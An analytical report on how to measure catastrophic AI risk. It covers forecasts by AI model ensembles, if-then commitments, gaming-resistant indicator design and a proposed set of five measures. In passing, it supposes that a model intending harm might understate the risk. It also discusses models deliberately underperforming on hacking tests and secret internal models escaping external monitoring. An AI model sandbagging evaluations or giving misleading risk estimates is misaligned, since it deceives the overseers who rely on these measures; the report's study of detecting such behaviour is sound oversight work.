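| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
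| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

AIRO's figures work out to a danger from AI of roughly 0.3% a year between 2031 and 2050, and roughly 0.15% a year in the second half of the century. The models' forecasts seem to imply a dangerous period followed by a safer one.

AIRO also connects risk to capability. The models forecast the top score on Epoch's index six months ahead and estimate the risk if the score turns out higher or lower than forecast. In September the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. A world with faster progress would probably differ in other ways too, so the higher score wouldn't necessarily be the cause of the extra risk.

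By the time Harford described AIRO in October, its figure for an AI catastrophe by 2050 had dropped below 5%, while its figure for a catastrophe from any cause was still 8.5%. The drop may be noise, because a real fall in AI risk should have lowered the total too, unless another risk had grown by the same amount.

A change of models could produce much larger jumps. At launch, estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). If the other two models answered 5.5% and 6.5%, the median would be the published 6%. Replacing GPT-6 Astra with a new model that answered 1.5% would then lower the median to 3.5%, even though no model had changed its forecast. AIRO's rule guarantees such replacements, since newer models keep taking the top places on Epoch's index. The institute could reduce this problem by running old and new models side by side for a few months, much as NOAA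 compares its instruments. It already publishes each model's forecast separately, which helps.

### AI systems as judges of AI

AI models asked how likely AI is to kill people may understate the risk. A model that intended harm would have a reason to give a low number, and a company could train its models to sound reassuring. The four models at launch were two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. If both of one company's models had answered zero, the median would have been half the lower of the other company's two answers.

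There is no sign that anyone has done this. For 2050 the ensemble gave three times the probability that the LEAP experts did, and models built to reassure would probably have given a lower one. The companies could also have a motive to make the risk look larger. The Clark Center Forum notes that cynics see a reason for AI companies to talk up the power of their technology before selling shares.

Circularity is a more likely problem. The models learned from text full of human opinions about AI risk, and when they search the web they can find LEAP's medians and the P(doom) figures of well-known researchers. Their forecasts may therefore partly recombine existing ones. If experts start consulting AIRO before they answer, agreement between AIRO and the experts will mean even less.

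The main reason to trust AIRO is the models' forecasting record. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) tried the question of whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, which won't be resolved for years. One AI forecaster estimated a 7% chance, another 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5% to 10%. The first AI forecaster took five minutes and $8 to produce an answer with 212 sources.

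This agreement is encouraging, but all three could be making the same mistake. A forecaster's track record on ForecastBench is stronger evidence, though it covers only questions that have already resolved. None of those involved the death of a tenth of humanity, so a good record doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a 0.5% chance of such an event from a 5% chance.

### Why the score arrives too late

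Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made forecasting tournaments famous and helps run AIRO, tested experts by defining an event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting to see whether it happened. Harford points out that this method is not fully satisfactory when the event is human extinction.

Even a decade without a catastrophe would barely help to show which forecast is right. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.12%, which differ by a factor of more than 160. If the concerned group spread its 20% evenly over the 77 years or so, it would give the first ten years a 97.1% chance of passing safely. The sceptics would give them 99.98%. Someone who began by thinking the groups equally likely to be right would, after ten safe years, put the chance that the sceptics are right at only 50.7%.

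Sets of forecasts are usually checked for calibration, meaning that events given a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time. This is hard to check at very low probabilities. If a forecaster gives each of 200 events a 0.5% chance, one should happen on average. If the true chance is 1%, two should happen on average, and that difference is too small to distinguish from luck. Detecting the error reliably would take thousands of independent questions, and there aren't that many independent threats that could bring civilisation close to ending.

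### Partial checks

Some parts of a long forecast can be tested within months, including forecasters' views on the pace of AI progress, which affect their estimates of risk. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

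This weakens the usual argument for trusting superforecasters over AI specialists, which relies on the superforecasters' record, mostly in geopolitics. The sceptics' risk estimates may also have been too low, since LEAP's experts link faster progress to more danger. But someone can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that society would stop it from killing 800 million people, and Todd's results don't test the second belief.

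AIRO's own forecast can be tested in a similar way in March 2027, for which it predicts a score of 176 on Epoch's index. Claude Fable 5.2 had already reached 174 by November. Epoch had revised its method in between, which complicates the comparison, but a score far above 176 would suggest that the models also underestimate progress.

The forecasts behind the MIT survey rely on the same trends. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panellist who expected models to complete 40- to 80-hour software tasks reliably by 2030. If METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months held and 80% horizons stayed at a fifth of 50% horizons, models would complete 80-hour tasks four times out of five by about the start of 2028. The panel might well answer differently today, so a survey like this must be repeated on a fixed schedule to be a useful indicator.

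Smaller disasters provide another check on the forecasts. AIRO forecasts harms at increasing levels of severity, with thresholds for deaths, illness or economic damage, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. Harford thinks we might well learn something about the larger risks from smaller losses. If forecasters are badly wrong about the less severe harms, there is less reason to trust them about the most severe. Accurate forecasts of smaller harms are weaker evidence that forecasters can be trusted on the larger ones, because a run of costly cyberattacks may have little in common with a loss of control over AI.

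Near-term questions also need careful wording. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released, so a forecaster who had correctly expected governments to intervene soon would have received no credit.

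Another approach ties the probability to a test result that anyone can follow. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, those rates amount to chances of about 3% and 14%. Neither probability can be checked soon, but the test result can be published the day a model passes, and the experts have already estimated how much higher the risk would then be.

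### What a government could do with the number

The MIT AI Risk Initiative argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. LEAP's estimate is only 0.3%, but a 0.3% chance of 800 million deaths is still an expected 2.4 million deaths by 2030. At the slow-progress figure of 0.08%, the expected toll is 640,000. A government that counted expected deaths would have reason to act on any of these estimates, so it may not need to know which is right.

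A government with an accurate estimate of the risk would still need to know what to do about it. Harford recalls a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops, so even an accurate total would not have saved them. Similarly, a minister who knows that the chance of catastrophe by 2050 is 2% still doesn't know whether to spend money on hospital software, stockpiles of medicine or inspectors inside AI companies.

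## How the candidates compare and what a small set could contain

The table rates the seven kinds of AI measure on the six tests, with atmospheric CO2 for comparison. The ratings are judgements about the best public version of each measure as of December 2026.

| Measure | Validity | Comparability over time | Resistance to gaming | Timeliness | Comprehensibility | Link to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
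| Atmospheric CO2 | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Medium | Weak |
| Training compute | Weak | Medium | Medium | Weak | Medium | Strong |
| Time horizon | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Merged benchmark score | Medium | Medium | Medium | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Strong | Weak | Weak | Medium | Medium | Strong |
| Incident counts | Medium | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
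| Companies' internal measures | Medium | Weak | Weak | Medium | Medium | Strong |
| Direct estimates of risk | Unknown | Weak | Medium | Strong | Strong | Weak |

Several ratings are open to dispute. Training compute is rated "medium" for resistance to gaming because chips and data centres are hard to hide, although a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. Dangerous-capability evaluations are "strong" on validity only as a measure of the hazard. Incident counts are "weak" on timeliness, even though the OECD's monitor adds entries every day, because a catastrophe would appear in them only after it had happened. Direct estimates of risk concern exactly the right quantity, but their validity is unknown because nobody can check their accuracy.

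Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because a timely, easily understood measure is still useless if it measures the wrong thing. An indicator can also be valuable without passing every test, as CO2 is despite its weak link to decisions.

### Why the best data are furthest from harm

The measures that are hardest to fake are the least informative about harm. Compute is physical, but many other things affect whether it leads to a disaster. Tests of hacking or virology skills measure something much closer to the harm, but their results depend on how hard the testers try and what companies disclose.

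A 2026 report from the American research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues), similarly rates trends in compute and capital investment as highly robust signals in AI forecasting, and predictions of specific dates and economic effects as weak ones. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, so the high rating for compute doesn't mean that it predicts the future accurately.

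A better test probably can't avoid this trade-off, because whether chips lead to a catastrophe depends partly on what people decide to train, whom they give it to and how they protect it. A measure taken before those decisions can't include their effects, but measuring later usually requires information from the people who made them.

### What none of the candidates measures

No candidate separately measures the strength of safeguards, society's exposure or its vulnerability. Incident counts and direct estimates reflect all three together, so they don't show which one has changed. Companies' own monitoring has the same gap. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind half marks for tracking risk because its framework monitored only capabilities.

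A formula from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, shows how much this can matter:

extra harm = (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

Suppose criminals attempt one kind of cyberattack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The yearly harm is $200 million. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the harm rises to $450 million, so the model adds $250 million. If faster software fixes brought the success rate back to 2%, the model would add only $100 million, even though it would be just as capable.

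Anterola and colleagues also multiply harm by a factor for how a company releases the model. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through the company's servers. It is lower if access is restricted and can be higher if the model is downloadable. With factors of 0.2 and 2, the extra $250 million would become $50 million or $500 million, so the same capability score could go with a tenfold difference in harm. They say their values are illustrative, and their evidence is weakest for these release factors.

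The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework is an attempt to measure the missing parts, which it divides into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as how much a country relies on digital services. Coping capacity covers what helps immediately after a shock, and adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies that reduce the risk. Gandhi and colleagues left out loss of control over AI because the definitions needed to assess it were still underdeveloped.

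Gandhi and colleagues' trial on Australia shows how much the choice of data matters. The International Telecommunication Union placed the country in its top "role-modelling" tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of Australian government entities met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024. A country can have excellent policies and follow few of them. Gandhi and colleagues also had to use the number of software developers on GitHub as a proxy for the supply of cybersecurity professionals. Their results include no figure for how quickly Australian organisations install software fixes.

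A usable measure would need the same data collected regularly from many countries, evidence that a better reading means less harm, and a standard for what is good enough. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests a possible source for that standard, arguing that governments can define the response they would need across many possible futures much more easily than they can compare the risks. Britain has a National Capabilities Assessment that tests the government's ability to respond to emergencies. For AI, the standard might be that hospitals can restore their systems from backups within two days. But the paper found no existing resource that systematically identifies the response needed for a wide range of AI scenarios.

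### Existing proposals for small sets

Several organisations have already put a selection of AI measures in one place.

| Proposal | Producer | Contents | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trajectory indicators | RAND | Five areas to monitor | One-off report in 2026 |
| *Faster Than Oversight* | GLOBAÏA | Eight headline numbers, with charts on capability, incidents, money and forecasts | Two series monthly, the rest periodically |
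| AI Risk Navigator | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Linked data on risks, incidents and governance documents | First version in April 2026; more datasets planned |

RAND's set is the most carefully argued. Each of its five areas relates to a question on which forecasters disagree:

- *Fluid intelligence*: can current methods produce real reasoning on new problems?
- *R&D automation*: could AI speed up its own development?
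- *Economic utility*: how long does it take for a new ability to change the economy?
- *Compute investment*: does spending more on training still produce better models?
- *Sensitive capabilities*: can models carry out dangerous operations, or do they only know about them?

These questions are good for predicting advanced AI, but they don't cover everything needed to track risk. Only the last area is directly about danger, and none is about safeguards or society's ability to cope. A one-off assessment like this also becomes outdated quickly. The report describes models as well below expert level on the mathematics test FrontierMath, but GPT-6 Astra has since nearly mastered even its hardest tier.

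GLOBAÏA's *Faster Than Oversight* is closer to a working public dashboard. It updates Epoch's index and METR's time horizon automatically each month, and every chart is dated. But it mostly republishes other groups' data, so it can't fill the gaps in that data. One of its own estimates is that spending on AI capability is about 700 to 1,400 times spending on safety. The range is wide because the higher figure includes all capital spending by the big technology companies. Its incident chart shows one example per type of failure per year, so it illustrates the dangers but can't show a trend.

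The MIT tool, described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026), is more like a library catalogue than a headline indicator. A researcher can choose a type of risk and see the related incidents and governance documents side by side.

### Should a reading trigger action?

The value of any set of indicators depends partly on what happens when one of them crosses a threshold. Under an "if-then commitment", a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a specific dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those safeguards aren't in place.

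Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop if-then commitments, makes the case for them in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He argues that people who expect danger soon and people who don't can both accept them, because the sceptics expect them to require little more than some testing. He adds that they help companies plan, since a company that expects a model to reach the threshold in two years knows when its security has to be ready. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, wants government agencies to go further and have certain readings automatically trigger restricted access to an AI system, an independent review or suspension of its use. He has not tested the scheme.

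Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as "trip wires". They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance once a model reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI has passed professional exams and saturated tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically.

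*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the opposite conclusion from much the same history. It lists commitments someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI showed apparently deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have now done or nearly done everything on the list, so companies should pause, as they would have promised to. The post fairly warns that people easily move a threshold once they reach it. But a threshold from 2020 could have been a bad one, and people have since learned which abilities are dangerous in practice.

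The record of real commitments supports both sides. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they couldn't rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards that May and credits its policy with pushing it to develop them. But when it announced the third version of that policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

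Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and many of its targets are public goals instead of firm commitments. A company that acts alone has a reason to relax its rule if its competitors ignore the same danger. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) points out that Anthropic's framework allowed weaker safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold without them.

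Despite its warning, the RAND report recommends "explicit triggers" for reassessing plans, including AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Even this trigger is hard to apply. By Anthropic's figures, the company was well below the threshold in August if only work that Claude leads counts as substantially automated, but far above it if collaboration counts too.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a trigger should do. A reading has to be very reliable if it forces a halt, but it can be rougher if it only forces a review. Suppose a test's error has a standard deviation of 10 points and a model becomes dangerous at 100. To catch about 95% of models that are truly at 100, the trigger has to be set at 84. But then a model that is truly at 80 will set it off about one time in three. A false alarm seems acceptable if it leads to a month of outside examination, but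 probably not if it stops a company's work indefinitely.

A sensible rule would therefore require a review by a fixed date and a published decision, with a temporary restriction if the developer refuses to cooperate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that lawmakers should be able to replace the metric as well as change the threshold.

Waiting periods depend less on test scores. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legal "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. According to Parekh (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait is easy to check, but it is the same for a slightly better model as for a much more dangerous one unless somebody measures the difference.

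### Making the numbers harder to game

If indicator readings affect what companies are allowed to do, companies will have reasons to influence them. Several design choices would make the readings harder to influence, but each has a drawback.

| Design choice | What it makes harder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent producer | Choosing a flattering method | Needs secure funding and access to models |
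| Unpublished test items | Training a model on the answers | Outsiders can't check the quality of the test |
| Overlap between old and new versions | Hiding a break in the series | Two tests must run at once, and old models must stay available |
| Paired measures | Moving one number on its own | More to explain, and more false alarms |
| Published uncertainty | Presenting noise as improvement | A less dramatic headline |
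| Audit rights | Hiding or selecting records | New laws, and findings that may stay confidential |

Sarma and colleagues recommend several kinds of test that lose their value at different rates. Some would add new questions every month, some would generate tasks during the test, and others would stay secret under strict access controls. They want this work done outside the AI companies, with steady funding instead of one-time grants.

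Linking an old test to its replacement can require scoring many models on both. Suppose the difference between a model's old and new scores varies across models with a standard deviation of 10 points. Linking the tests with four models then gives a standard error of 5 points, and using 25 models reduces it to 2. These errors accumulate with each replacement. After four replacements, each with an independent standard error of 5 points, the standard error between the first and last versions is 10 points. Changing the test every year could therefore obscure the long-term trend, even if the error from each change looks small.

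The best pairs of indicators combine a number that companies want to be high with one they want to be low. Developers like to advertise a high score on Epoch's index but may prefer a low score on a hacking test. If a model's general score jumped while its hacking score stayed the same, an evaluator should look for deliberate underperformance on the hacking test. The mismatch wouldn't be proof, because it may have an innocent explanation, such as the model being trained mainly for mathematics.

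Audit rights matter most for work inside companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds that current mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report. It suggests standard reports to governments and outside auditors, with stricter requirements for the most capable companies. Amodei also wants the law to require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, and notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for similar steps across the industry. METR's work at Anthropic depends on the company's consent, which is one weakness that legal audit rights would remove.

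A published curve can still become a goal. Gordon Moore, whom Sarma and colleagues quote, said his law about computer chips became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. A famous graph of AI capability could encourage a race in the same way, which is a reason to give safeguards and preparedness equal prominence.

### Who could run it

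The International AI Safety Report is an obvious candidate because it already reviews evidence on many kinds of AI risk, and governments and researchers know it. But its main editions have come out about a year apart, and METR's time horizon now grows roughly tenfold in a year. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. The report also reviews other people's research and runs no tests of its own.

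In climate science, NOAA and Scripps measure CO2, the WMO publishes the headline indicators, and the IPCC assesses the evidence. The International AI Safety Report could fill roughly the IPCC's role for AI by approving the definitions and reviewing annually whether each indicator still measures what it should. Government bodies such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could run the secret tests, while METR and Epoch could provide independent checks.

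Someone would still have to publish the numbers every quarter. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, proposed a new international body as a step countries could agree on before more serious regulation. A new body could be designed for the job, but it would take time to set up and would have no access to models at first. A small secretariat attached to the International AI Safety Report would probably be faster to set up. In either case, no single government or AI company should provide most of the funding, given how the World Bank's dependence on powerful members affected *Doing Business*.

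### One possible set

Five measures would cover the main parts of the risk without combining them into one score.

| Measure | What it covers | Unit | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability before safeguards, for the best closed and best downloadable models | Hazard | Length of task completed on a fixed budget | Government institutes |
| Time until a downloadable model matches the best closed one | Exposure | Months | The same tests |
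| Effort needed to get past leading models' safeguards | Safeguards | Hours of expert work | Government institutes |
| Pace of AI progress inside companies | Warning of sudden change | Multiple of an earlier pace | Embedded evaluators |
| Time hospitals and power companies take to install urgent software fixes | Vulnerability | Days | National cybersecurity agencies |

Two of the measures are lengths of time, so people can compare them directly. If a downloadable model matches the best closed one after five months and a tenth of hospitals take more than six months to install urgent fixes, those hospitals will still be running software with known flaws when almost anyone can use AI to exploit them. A minister can understand this without a weighted index, and can respond by helping the slowest hospitals.

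The biggest omission is biology. Anterola and colleagues found no biology test that was unsaturated, widely accepted and relevant to the whole process of making and using a weapon. On a test of virology troubleshooting, models score about 52% and experts average about 22%, but that test covers only one stage of the process. Anthropic's trials with people come closest to covering all of it, but other groups can't replicate them. In those trials, help from Claude Opus 4 improved people's scores by a factor of 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so these differences could be noise. Until there is a better test, biology would need a short written judgement next to the five numbers.

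Even the hacking measure may stop being useful as models improve. Anterola and colleagues describe AISI's 32-step simulated network as unsaturated, but Mythos Preview had already completed it in most of its attempts. The testers would need to have harder tasks ready before models can reliably complete the current ones.

### Stress-testing the set

If the best closed models stopped improving, downloadable models would keep catching up, giving many more people access to dangerous abilities. A graph of only the closed models' hacking ability would go flat, which people might take as good news. The lag in months wouldn't show the wider access either, because it could stay at five months until the downloadable models had caught up completely. The first measure therefore needs separate lines for closed and downloadable models. The publisher would also have to check that the closed models had really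 stopped improving, since a saturated test produces a flat line too.

Suppose instead that a company secretly builds a much stronger model and uses it only for its own research. Tests of public models would not detect it. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a model six months ahead of the public ones would have about three times their time horizon. If the secret model had also doubled the pace of progress inside the company, its time horizon could be ten times as long as theirs. Only the fourth measure could reveal this, and only at companies that admit evaluators. None of the measures would detect a secret project elsewhere, although satellite images might show that its owner had enough chips.

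*A change in reporting.* Finally, suppose that evaluators put the pace of progress at three companies at 2, 1.5 and 1.2 times the earlier rate, an average of about 1.6. If the fastest company then stops cooperating, the average of the other two is 1.35, and the industry appears to have slowed. Publishing each company's figure separately, with a visible gap for any company that withdraws, would prevent this mistake. A change in testing methods could also cause a false jump in the first measure. For example, raising the limit on how much computing a model can use would lift the results of the most capable models, as AISI found. The publisher would have to report results under both the old and new limits for at least a year, so that readers would not mistake the effect of the higher limit for an increase in danger.
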